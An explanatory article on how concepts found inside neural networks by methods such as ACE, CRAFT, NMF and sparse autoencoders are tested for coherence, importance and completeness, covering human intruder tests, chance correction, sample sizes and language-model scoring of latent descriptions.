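# How concepts discovered in neural networks are tested for coherence, importance and completeness

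## What a discovered concept is and what has to be shown about it

Concept discovery methods help explain neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current systems that recognise images or write text. They search the numbers inside a trained network for recurring patterns, then show people the inputs in which each pattern is strongest. Researchers hope that each pattern is an idea a person would recognise, such as a wheel or a striped texture, and that the network relies on it. Because they don't choose the ideas in advance, they have to test for both afterwards.

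Concept discovery grew out of dissatisfaction with older kinds of explanation. Heatmaps colour the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision, which shows a user which part of a picture was decisive but not what about it mattered. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, does use concepts, but a person must first choose each one and collect labelled examples of it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that people may not think of the right concepts. Their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), needs no labelled examples of concepts.

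### From activations to concept scores

An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and the last layer gives a score for every class, such as "chain saw" or "police van". An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer computes for an input or part of an input. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of VGG-16, an older image classifier. Its fifth convolution layer turns a 224 × 224 pixel picture into a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Those 512 numbers are the position's activation, and they reflect a 164 × 164 pixel square of the picture.

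A single one of those 512 numbers often responds to several unrelated things, so discovery methods look for combinations of them. They run n images, or pieces of images, through the network and write the activations as the rows of a matrix A. They then look for two other matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is a concept vector, a direction in activation space that represents one candidate concept, and V as a whole is the dictionary. Each row of U holds the concept scores for one input, which measure how strongly that input expresses each concept. The algorithm picks U and V to make the reconstruction error ‖A − UVᵀ‖² small. This error is the sum of the squared differences between the real activations A and the reconstructed activations UVᵀ.

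Some invented numbers make this concrete. Take a layer that computes only three numbers, and a dictionary with two concept vectors, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). An image with the activation (4, 3, 3) is twice the first vector plus once the second, so its concept scores are 2 and 1. Real activations do not divide so evenly and the algorithm settles for the nearest fit. (Some authors compute scores differently. Yeh and colleagues start from the inner product of the activation with each concept vector, which agrees with the best-fit scores when the vectors have unit length and stand at right angles, and in general not otherwise.)

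Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main discovery methods all solve this one problem and differ in what they require of U and V:

- K-means clustering, which ACE uses, gives each activation exactly one nonzero score, so the concept vectors are the centres of clusters.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the concept vectors stand at right angles and chooses the directions along which the activations vary most.
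- Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both matrices, so concepts can add up but never cancel.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that computes the scores from the activation and leaves only a few of them above zero, typically with many more concept vectors than the activation has numbers.

The restrictions reduce accuracy. Near the output of ResNet50, another image classifier, Fel and colleagues measured relative reconstruction errors of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. They still preferred NMF, because PCA represents every image with all the concepts and k-means uses only one. Researchers have since turned to sparse autoencoders for much of this work. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports that on four large vision models, sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations better than the classical methods at the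 same sparsity. Researchers can also train them with ordinary deep learning tools. Their dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. That is 32 times the length of the activation. Researchers call each entry a latent and treat it as a candidate concept.

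### What the user gets to see

These matrices would mean little to a user, so the methods illustrate each concept with examples. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) introduced an NMF method of the same name, which takes the images that a network assigns to a class, cuts them into crops and factorizes the crops' activations. For the class "chain saw", the user sees six groups of crops, each containing the crops that score highest on one concept. A bar beside each group shows the concept's estimated importance for the class, and a heatmap marks where the concept occurs in a particular picture. The concepts "seem to be" the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

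The hedge comes from the paper itself and is needed because NMF returned six columns of numbers, and the word "jeans" came from people looking at crops. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division of labour for discovery methods in general: the algorithm fits the concepts without annotations, and users identify and name them from images or heatmaps.

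Nothing in the fitting step refers to human perception. A set of similar-looking top examples doesn't prove much either, since any direction in activation space, even a random one, ranks the inputs and so has a top ten. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) adds that scores on a random direction still carry information about the class, because they are a projection of activations that carry it. A correlation between a concept's scores and the class "chain saw" is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents a meaningful concept.

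A good fit is weak evidence too. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 directions at a time from a known list of 3,200, using some far more often than others. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover the list. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all from the most frequent ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. The data are synthetic and assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, the assumption that motivates sparse autoencoders. Even when that assumption holds, the fit did not distinguish a dictionary with 7% of the true directions from one with 43%. NMF has a related weakness. It generally reaches only a local minimum of the error, and even an exact solution is generally not unique, according to *Nonnegative matrix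 factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025).

### The St Bernard on the grass

Even if the search has found a real pattern and everyone agrees on what it is, that pattern may play no part in what the network does with the picture. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a "grass" concept may be important for describing the activations that a photograph of a St Bernard produces, yet unnecessary for classifying the dog.

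The invented numbers from before show how this can happen. Let (2, 0, 1) be the vector for grass and (0, 3, 1) the vector for the dog's head, and let the network's St Bernard score be the weighted sum of the activation's three numbers, with weights 1, 1 and −2. The activation (4, 3, 3) then gives 4 + 3 − 6 = 1. Removing the grass leaves (0, 3, 1), which also gives 3 − 2 = 1. Grass contributed nothing to the class score, even though its concept score was twice that of the head and a dictionary without it would rebuild the activation badly. When only a linear step separates the layer from the output, a concept's contribution is its score multiplied by the inner product of its vector with the class weights, so it can't be judged from the concept score alone. Further from the output, the remaining layers are not linear, and the contribution can't be calculated with such a simple product.

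Users cannot rely on common sense to tell which patterns matter to a network. Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and found that the asphalt under police vans was unimportant, as one would hope. But for basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers looked through 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

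### Five requirements

Ghorbani and colleagues listed properties that a concept-based explanation should have rather than defining "concept" precisely. The first property is meaningfulness, which requires that an example of a concept make sense on its own and that different people attach similar meanings to it. An image segment showing a wheel makes sense on its own, while a single pixel does not. A concept fails this requirement if people shown the same examples describe them in unrelated words.

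Coherence, the second, requires the examples of a concept to look like one another and different from the examples of other concepts. If judges cannot spot an example slipped in from elsewhere, the group is not coherent. Ten crops of ten different objects would be incoherent as a group even if each object were recognisable. Ten crops of the same greyish smear might be coherent even if nobody could name them. ACE approaches coherence indirectly, by clustering image segments that lie close together in the network's activation space. This relies on closeness in that space matching human judgements of similarity, and the ACE paper tested the resulting clusters on human judges.

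The third requirement is importance, which Ghorbani and colleagues define as the concept's presence being necessary for the correct prediction of the class. If the prediction stays the same when the concept is removed, the concept fails this requirement, though removing a concept cleanly is harder than describing the test. ACE ranks its concepts by a much weaker measure, the TCAV score, which is the fraction of the class's images whose class score rises when the activation is moved slightly towards the concept. A tiny rise in every image would give a score of 100%, even if the concept were not necessary for any of them.

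The restriction to correct predictions is also awkward, because mistakes are often what people most want explained. CRAFT therefore selects images by what the network predicted, whether or not the prediction was right. When ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", Fel and colleagues used CRAFT to trace the error to two concepts, which they read as dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling.

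The ACE paper calls its list of requirements a starting point, and Yeh and colleagues soon added completeness. This is the claim that the concept scores together, without the rest of the activation, are enough to recover the network's output. A method can return ten important concepts that together still fall far short of accounting for the predictions. In an extreme example from Yeh and colleagues, the output depends on whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no features are present, so someone who knows all but one of the features can do no better than guess. The claim of completeness fails if even the best function of the scores predicts the output much worse than the network does. Nobody can try every function, so a failure is provisional, and researchers disagree about how complex a function to allow.

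Here reconstruction does buy a guarantee. Kůr and colleagues, who measure incompleteness as an error, proved that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The fidelity error is the gap between the network's normal output and its output when it runs on the rebuilt activations. L bounds how fast the output can change as the activation changes. A near-perfect reconstruction therefore leaves little of the prediction unaccounted for, unless L is large. This guarantee applies to the dictionary as a whole, not to individual concepts. For example, a dictionary with one concept vector for each of the network's own neurons would give exact reconstruction and perfect completeness, but it would not help the user understand the network any better.

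Stability, the other later addition, is the claim that the dictionary reflects the network and its data rather than one particular run of the search. Fel and colleagues included it among their measures in 2023, testing it by repeating the search on different subsets of the images. A second run whose concepts have no counterparts in the first counts against the claim, and sparse autoencoders can fail in this way when only the random seed changes. Several dictionaries may fit the same activations equally well, so a failure does not show that either one is wrong, but it does weaken the case for presenting one of them as *the* concepts of the network. Passing is not enough to establish the claim, since an algorithm that returned the same arbitrary vectors every time would be perfectly stable.

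Other papers use different criteria. *FACE* (2025), for instance, calls for faithful explanations, meaning that the concepts they highlight are the ones the network uses. It also calls for sparse explanations, in which a few concepts account for most of the importance, because users find these easier to follow.

### Claims about people and claims about the network

Meaningfulness, coherence and usefulness are claims about people. Concepts are useful if someone who sees them can do something better than before, such as predict the network's next output. An intruder test could be run with the network switched off, because once the algorithm has produced its examples, only the judges' reactions count. Importance and completeness are claims about the network, and the tests for them need no human judge. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*,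 make the same distinction between interpretability, which researchers assess with human studies, and faithfulness, which requires a comparison with the network's own outputs. Stability belongs to neither group because it compares runs of the search with each other. Both kinds of claim depend on it, since there is little point in establishing that a concept is coherent or important if the next run will not contain it.

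Whether a concept makes sense to people and whether it reflects what happens inside the model have to be shown separately. Fel and colleagues warn in *Archetypal SAE* that an explanation can make sense to people without reflecting what the model does. *FaCT* (2025) presents a type of network whose design makes every concept's contribution to the output faithful, but notes that this does not guarantee interpretable concepts.

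Everyday statements about networks often combine two claims without separating them. "The network recognises chain saws partly by the jeans" means that the crops in one group show jeans and that the chain-saw score depends on the direction those crops share. People have to judge the first claim, while only an experiment on the network can establish the second. Even if the score does depend on that direction, the statement would be wrong if the direction represents the colour blue instead of jeans.

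## Intruder and naming tests with human judges

The usual check on coherence is the intruder test, in which people try to spot an example that researchers have added from outside the concept. Researchers first used the test on lists of words, ten years before they applied it to ACE's image segments.

### Five words and an intruder

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised the test for topic models, which are statistical models that describe each document in a large collection as a mixture of topics. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and the algorithm works the topics out from the documents without any labels. Researchers presented a topic through its most probable words, much as they now present a concept through its highest-scoring crops, and mostly took it for granted that the words meant something. The test goes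 as follows:

1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Draw an intruder at random from the words that have a low probability in this topic but a high probability in another. The low probability makes it unlikely that the intruder fits the theme after all. The high probability elsewhere stops people from rejecting it merely because it is rare.
3. Shuffle the six words.
4. Ask several people, separately, which word does not belong.
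5. Compute the fraction of people who chose the intruder and compare it with 1/6, the average result of blind guessing.

The score is the fraction of the S judges who pick the intruder, (1/S) Σ 1(iₛ = ω), where iₛ is the word judge s chose, ω is the intruder, and 1(…) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple" at once. In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", the words share no theme, so people pick different ones.

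Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model on texts from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, putting each question to eight crowd workers. The correlated topic model, which was usually best at predicting the words of new documents, did worst in the tests with human judges. A topic model can therefore fit its data well without finding meaningful topics, just as a dictionary can give good reconstructions without being meaningful.

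One of the newspaper topics had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the algorithm had put that word in the topic. At most one worker can have found the planted word, so the topic scored 0.125 or less, below the 0.167 expected from guessing. But these workers weren't guessing, and their near-unanimous choice of "taxis" is better evidence of a coherent topic than a score of 0.17 from random answers would be. It helps to look at which wrong answers people gave as well as how many.

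### Finding and naming ACE's concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues adapted the test to images. Each question showed six images, one of them conceptually different from the rest. Fifteen questions used concepts that ACE had discovered, and fifteen used concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. Four more were unscored practice questions. The 30 participants correctly answered 99% of the questions about discovered concepts and 97% of those about hand-labelled ones.

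In a second experiment, 30 people chose the more meaningful of two sets of images. One set had four segments of a single ACE concept, along with the photographs they came from. The other had four random segments from images of the same class. Participants picked the concept 95.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test is easy to pass, since a concept only has to seem more meaningful than random segments.

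The participants then described their chosen set in one word. On average, 56% used the most frequent word or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most frequent. For one concept, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". All 27 saw a person in the pictures, but they disagreed about what the concept was, which matters for understanding what the network responds to. The measured agreement also depends on which words count as synonyms. Treating all four words as synonyms would raise it from 19 to 27 for this concept.

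*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) reports similar tests of a method that starts from the directions along which activations vary most. The method ranks these directions by their effect on the output and splits any that cover several unrelated things. Thirty participants answered ten intruder questions, each with five images masked to show only the regions where a concept was strong. Four images illustrated one concept and the fifth came from another concept vector. Average accuracy was 0.88.

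Their naming results look much better than ACE's because they measured agreement differently. Some participants wrote labels, and others then said whether they agreed with those labels. Agreement exceeded 91% on every question. Accepting someone else's label is easier than coming up with the same one, since a person who would have written "face" may also accept "person". Agreement was relatively low for dog breeds, where people disagreed about which animal the masked images showed.

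### Choosing between two images

In another test, people predict which of two new images will activate part of a network more strongly. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to single units of an image classifier. A unit here is one channel of a layer, like one of VGG-16's 512 numbers, averaged over all positions in the image.

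The standard layout shows nine images that produce very high activations of the unit on one side of the screen and nine that produce very low activations on the other. Two more images, one from each extreme, appear in the middle. The participant decides which of the two belongs with the high-activation images, rates their confidence and then sees the right answer. The procedure only requires a number for each image, so it would work equally well with scores for a discovered concept.

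Borowski and colleagues tested how much people learn from feature visualisations, which are synthetic images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible. People who saw these images as references chose correctly between two photographs 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs as references, included as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came nearly four seconds faster. People without any references did little better than chance, so the correct photograph was not simply the more eye-catching of the two.

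Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same test to find out whether larger models are easier to understand. Larger models might be, because they have more units, so each could specialise in one thing, and because models trained on more data make decisions that more closely resemble human ones. The researchers tested 767 units from nine models. The smallest was GoogLeNet, a classifier almost a decade old at the time, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest had 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

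Neither kind of scale improved accuracy. With photographs as references, it was about 80% for every model, and the newest designs in the comparison did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Large training sets may have changed where the interpretable units are. In the two models trained on 400 million images, units in later layers were easier to predict than units in earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on less data.

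These results concern individual units in models that are several years old. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that their approach assumes the network stores its features in single units instead of spreading them over many. Concept discovery doesn't make that assumption, so the finding doesn't rule out that a dictionary's concepts become clearer in larger models.

### Correcting for guesses

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran an intruder test on 56 latents from sparse autoencoders for SmolLM2, a small language model. Each question had five short excerpts of text. Four activated the latent, with the activating words or word pieces highlighted, and one, the intruder, did not. Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges and found 65% of the intruders.

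Guessing would have given them 20%, but it gives 50% in a forced choice. A simple model of the judge allows for this. Suppose the judge knows the answer to a fraction c of the questions and picks at random among the k options for the rest. The expected accuracy is then

a = c + (1 − c)/k

and solving for c gives

c = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With five options and 65% accuracy, c = (0.65 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.56. The same correction can be applied to the other results.

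| Study and material | Options | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues, discovered concepts | 6 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, hand-labelled concepts | 6 | 97% | 0.96 |
| Graziani and colleagues, discovered concepts | 5 | 88% | 0.85 |
| Borowski and colleagues, units with photographs | 2 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, units with photographs | 2 | about 80% | about 0.60 |
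| Paulo and Belrose, latents | 5 | 65% | 0.56 |

After the correction, the gap between 80% for units and 65% for latents almost disappears. The correction doesn't adjust for the other differences between the studies, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

Real judges also have partial knowledge, which the model leaves out. A person who can always rule out three of five excerpts, and then guesses between the other two, gets 50% right. The formula gives this person a c of 0.375, although they never knew the answer. The "taxis" topic would score −0.05 or lower, and a share cannot be negative. It is therefore safer to read c as a position on a scale from guessing to a perfect score than as the share of questions that the judge understood.

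### How many answers are enough

An average over many concepts can be fairly precise even when the score of each concept is not. Paulo and Belrose typically answered 10 to 20 questions per latent. Suppose a judge gets 5 out of 10 right, with five options each time. The probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

Σ C(10, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ʲ ≈ 0.03, summed over j = 5 to 10

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the ten answers are right. For a single latent picked in advance, this would be reasonable evidence that the judge saw something. Over 56 latents, however, guessing alone would produce nearly two such results on average. To keep the risk of even one false alarm among all 56 below 5%, one would have to demand 7 correct answers out of 10.

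Measuring how coherent a concept is takes more data than showing that judges do better than guessing. For n independent answers and a true accuracy of a, the standard error, which is the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, is √(a(1 − a)/n). With a true accuracy of 0.65 and 10 answers, this is √(0.65 × 0.35/10) ≈ 0.15, so measured scores from 0.35 to 0.95, two standard errors either side, would be unsurprising. Paulo and Belrose sort latents into five grades of interpretability, each 0.2 wide, so an error of this size could put the same latent anywhere from the second-lowest grade to the highest.

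Zimmermann and colleagues decided in advance to collect 30 answers per unit, accepting a standard error of 0.1 for each unit. They built several trials for every unit, with three answers to each, so that no single odd photograph could decide its score. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that a reliable comparison of topic models needs at least 15 judges per topic. By that standard, the original study was too small, with only eight.

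Halving a standard error takes four times as many answers from paid judges. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Modern dictionaries can have ten times as many entries, which is one reason researchers have tried language models as judges.

Adding more judges does not make up for testing few concepts. ACE's 99% is based on about 450 answers, but these cover only 15 discovered concepts. Even if all 15 had been coherent and the researchers had chosen them at random, the true share of incoherent concepts could still have been as high as 18%. At that rate, a random sample of 15 would contain no incoherent concepts about once in twenty times.

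### What else moves the score

In a group of image crops that show car wheels, a patch of sky is an easy intruder to spot and a bicycle wheel is a hard one. A concept's score therefore depends on how the intruders are chosen as well as on the concept itself.

If the intruder comes from another concept in the same dictionary, the score depends partly on that other concept. Chang and colleagues suspected that this had lowered the correlated topic model's score, because a word planted in one topic might come from a closely related one. ACE also sometimes returns near-duplicates, such as the separate concepts Ghorbani and colleagues found for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces. Each may be coherent, but a calm patch among wavy ones would be hard to spot. But in a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, a random intruder will seldom come from a close neighbour, so judges can score well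 without being able to tell neighbouring concepts apart, which is half of what coherence requires.

Paulo and Belrose made the intruder as similar as they could to the other excerpts by taking it from the same latent. They divided each latent's activations into tenths by strength, chose four excerpts from one tenth and the intruder from another, and used a language model as the judge. The judge was right 51% of the time when the four excerpts came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, but only about 13% of the time when the strengths were reversed. If strong and weak excerpts expressed the same thing, both figures should have been near 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Presumably the weak excerpts vary so much that one of them often looks more out of place than the strong one.

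Judges may also find an intruder without noticing the theme. In the tests with latents, the intruder's highlighted words were chosen at random, with as many highlighted as in the other excerpts. If a latent tends to activate on several adjacent words, judges could spot the intruder by its scattered highlights without reading the text.

Even when the intruder is unrelated, accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the examples. For the latents, human accuracy was 78% on the strongest excerpts and 65% over the whole range. Zimmermann and colleagues found a steeper decline in two of their vision models. They kept the reference images at the extremes but replaced the two photographs in the middle with less extreme ones, first at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then at the 95th and the 85th. The first step alone lowered accuracy sharply with photographic references and brought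 it close to chance with synthetic ones, even though an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do.

The less extreme photographs do not seem to belong to a separate group that the references never illustrated. The researchers found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, with no sign of a separate group at the top. The units that people understood well in the easy version were often not the ones they understood well in the harder versions. A person who looks only at a concept's top ten examples may learn what its extremes look like and still be unable to predict it on ordinary images.

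Researchers also choose which concepts the judges see. ACE starts with 25 clusters per class, keeps the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each and discards clusters that are too small or come from too few images. This is legitimate because users also receive the filtered clusters, but the 99% applies only to those clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues do not say how they picked their 15 concepts from the many that ACE produced for 100 classes. Borowski and colleagues tested the effect of selection and found that units chosen for being easy to interpret had only a small, statistically insignificant advantage over random ones. With ten participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

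An intruder test cannot distinguish good concepts from better ones when judges answer almost every question correctly. In ACE's test, judges gave about 3 wrong answers out of 450 on discovered concepts and about 12 on hand-labelled ones. The questions were too easy to show whether the algorithm's concepts were more coherent than the human ones, and even a method with much better concepts could have scored at most one percentage point higher. Harder intruders would help, as would recording response times, which can still differ when accuracy does not.

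Scores also depend on what the judges know. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their texts because early participants had needed too much encyclopaedic knowledge. Hoyle and colleagues found two newspaper topics in which only 23% of people spotted the intruder. One contained words like "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker", the other "condolences", "mourns" and "board of directors". These topics reflect the newspaper's property listings and death notices, but they look like failures to judges who don't know it prints them. For image units, Borowski and colleagues found no difference between lay people and participants who knew about neural networks, but the photographs showed everyday things. Crops from medical scans might well need judges who know the subject.

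The same pool of judges can reach different conclusions if the question changes. Hoyle and colleagues found that a neural topic model did better than a classical one when crowd workers looked for intruders, but worse when they rated how well the words went together.

### From what people see to what the network uses

A high score doesn't show that the network uses the concept people saw, even when the test has hard intruders, moderate examples, enough answers and suitable judges. Any well-sorted set of pictures will score highly, whatever the network does with it. The hand-labelled concepts in ACE's control group came from a dataset of human annotations, and nobody had found them in the network, yet people answered 97% of the questions about them correctly.

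A discovered concept has a stronger link to the network, because the network's activations determined which images went into the group. But the judges may be relying on a different feature of those images. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably all show birds, so they would also share beaks, claws and blue sky. Judges who think the unit responds to birds would easily pass an intruder test, and a forced-choice test too, as long as the test images come from the same photo collection. To tell whether the unit responds to feathers or birds, one would have to test it on images that show only one of them, such as a feather duster and a plucked chicken. Synthetic images were supposed to solve this problem by showing only what the unit responds to, but people predicted activations less well with them than with photographs.

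A concept that people name correctly may still not affect the network's output. For example, one concept ACE found for police vans was the asphalt under them, which was unimportant. Ghorbani and colleagues and Graziani and colleagues each tested importance in separate experiments by removing concepts and measuring the effect on predictions.

Evidence on whether coherence is a useful hint of importance is thin and mixed. Ghorbani and colleagues report that incoherent concepts were never among the five most important in any of their 100 classes, but they judged incoherence by eye and measured importance only by the weak TCAV score. In contrast, Borowski and colleagues cite 2018 work by Morcos and colleagues suggesting that easily understood units play a smaller part in a network than others.

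An incoherent concept can also be important to the network. For the class "police van", the direction that Graziani and colleagues ranked highest responded to tyres and police graphics but also to the chests and paws of dogs. Discarding every direction that mixed unrelated things would have removed this one. They instead used clustering to split it into one vector for the police logo and another for dog fur.

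## Coherence scores from language models and embeddings

Dictionaries are usually too large for people to judge every concept. Collecting 30 answers for each of the 73,728 latents that Korznikov and colleagues trained for one small language model would cost about $260,000 at the price Zimmermann and colleagues estimated for image units. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical dictionary size of 16,384 to 262,144 latents, while studies that inspect latents by hand typically cover around a hundred.

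Researchers use language models to judge coherence in two ways. One model can write a description of a latent, and another can test how well the description predicts where the latent activates. Alternatively, a model can judge whether the examples that activate the latent belong together, without using a description.

### Scoring a written description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for scoring descriptions. They ran 10 million tokens (words or word pieces) through a language model and recorded where each latent activated. Llama 3.1 70b, another language model, received 40 excerpts per latent with the activating tokens marked, and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It described one latent, for example, as responding to feminine pronouns and nouns. A language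 model acting as scorer then reads the description and has to predict how the latent behaves on a set of excerpts. There are three common versions of this task:

- In simulation, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for individual neurons, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates at each token.
- In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and decides for each one whether the latent activates anywhere in it.
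- In fuzzing, every excerpt has some tokens marked. In some excerpts these are the tokens that activated the latent, in others they are not, and the scorer has to tell which excerpts have the right marks.

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. If aₜ is the actual strength at token t, âₜ the predicted one, and m and m̂ are their averages, then

r = Σ(aₜ − m)(âₜ − m̂) / √[Σ(aₜ − m)² × Σ(âₜ − m̂)²]

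Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation r unchanged, but predicting activity on the wrong token can lower it sharply. If only the third token of a four-token text activates the latent and the scorer predicts activity only on the second, r = −1/3. The same scorer would be right in detection, where it only has to judge whether the text activates the latent.

Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers often summarise as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating examples that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating examples that it rejects. Another common summary is the AUROC, the probability that a random activating example gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both. The two tasks expose different faults in a description. A description that names the right words but not the contexts in which they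 cause activation can do well in fuzzing and worse in detection, while one that has the right subject but the wrong words tends to do the opposite.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing partly to save money. They estimated that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each with Llama 3.1 70b would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation.

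They also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions fitted excerpts that activated the latents. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.69 between these ratings and fuzzing scores, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. *C²R* (2026) reports a similar check of a newer judge, GPT-5-mini, which matched human answers 97.3% of the time when predicting from descriptions whether latents would activate, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is more informative than the match rate, because two judges who nearly always answered "no" would also nearly always match.

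### What a description's score mixes together

Suppose a latent activates on misspellings such as "freind" and "adress", but the writer looks for a common subject and describes the latent as activating on words about personal letters. The description will score badly even though the latent is coherent. A weak scorer can also fail to apply a good description. The score therefore depends on the latent, the writer's skill and the scorer's skill.

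Paulo and colleagues found that latents scored higher than the network's own neurons, that larger models wrote descriptions that scored better, and that smaller scoring models gave lower scores. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did not write much better descriptions than Llama 3.1 70b, but it gave higher simulation scores on average. Descriptions written from the excerpts that activated a latent most strongly were concise but often failed on weaker ones, while those written from the whole range of excerpts were sometimes too broad to mean much.

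Some latents are hard to describe by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation. It activates wherever such words are likely to come next, and its detection score was only 0.6. Describing its effect on the output would have been simpler.

Kim and colleagues try to separate bad latents from bad descriptions by having three language models write descriptions independently. The latent is probably bad if the excerpts have no visible pattern and the three descriptions disagree. If people can see a pattern that none of the descriptions mentions, the descriptions are probably bad. Agreement among the descriptions is weaker evidence, because language models can share biases.

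Kim and colleagues also use Llama 3.1 70b both as one of the description writers and as the scorer, and acknowledge that a model may favour its own descriptions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by having two models from different developers test each other's descriptions. It also includes harder non-activating excerpts, in which the latent is inactive but another with a similar concept vector is active, so a description that fits both latents loses points.

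Scoring latents one at a time can still miss a failure of coherence. Kim and colleagues show two latents that both activate on tokens starting with "sta". Each could have an accurate description and a high score even if there were no meaningful difference between the tokens that activate one and those that activate the other. Only comparing the two latents would reveal the problem.

*FADE* (2025) warns that a single measure, such as simulation, can mislead, and uses four instead. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) adopts the same four and explains how to compute them. Clarity measures whether a language model can use the description to write text that activates the latent. Responsiveness and purity both rely on a model's ratings of how well texts match the description. Responsiveness measures whether matching texts activate the latent, and purity measures whether only matching texts activate it strongly.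 If responsiveness is high and purity is low, the description may be correct but cover only part of what activates the latent. Faithfulness measures whether the description fits the text that the network produces when researchers strengthen the latent.

### Repeating the measurement

A score is of little use for choosing latents if it changes whenever someone draws new excerpts. In 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text collection, the random draw of excerpts, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions, one at a time. The scorer was always Gemini Flash. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

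ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents is how much the same latent's score changes from one repetition to the next. An ICC near 1 means the differences between latents persist across repetitions. An ICC near 0 means they are almost entirely noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By convention, values under 0.5 count as poor and those above 0.75 as good. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

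| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of excerpts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Writer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The low values for different text collections may partly reflect real differences in the text, since a latent for computer code may be clearer on code than on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between two general collections of web text. A new random draw from the same collection should not matter, yet the ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict, for both simulation and detection.

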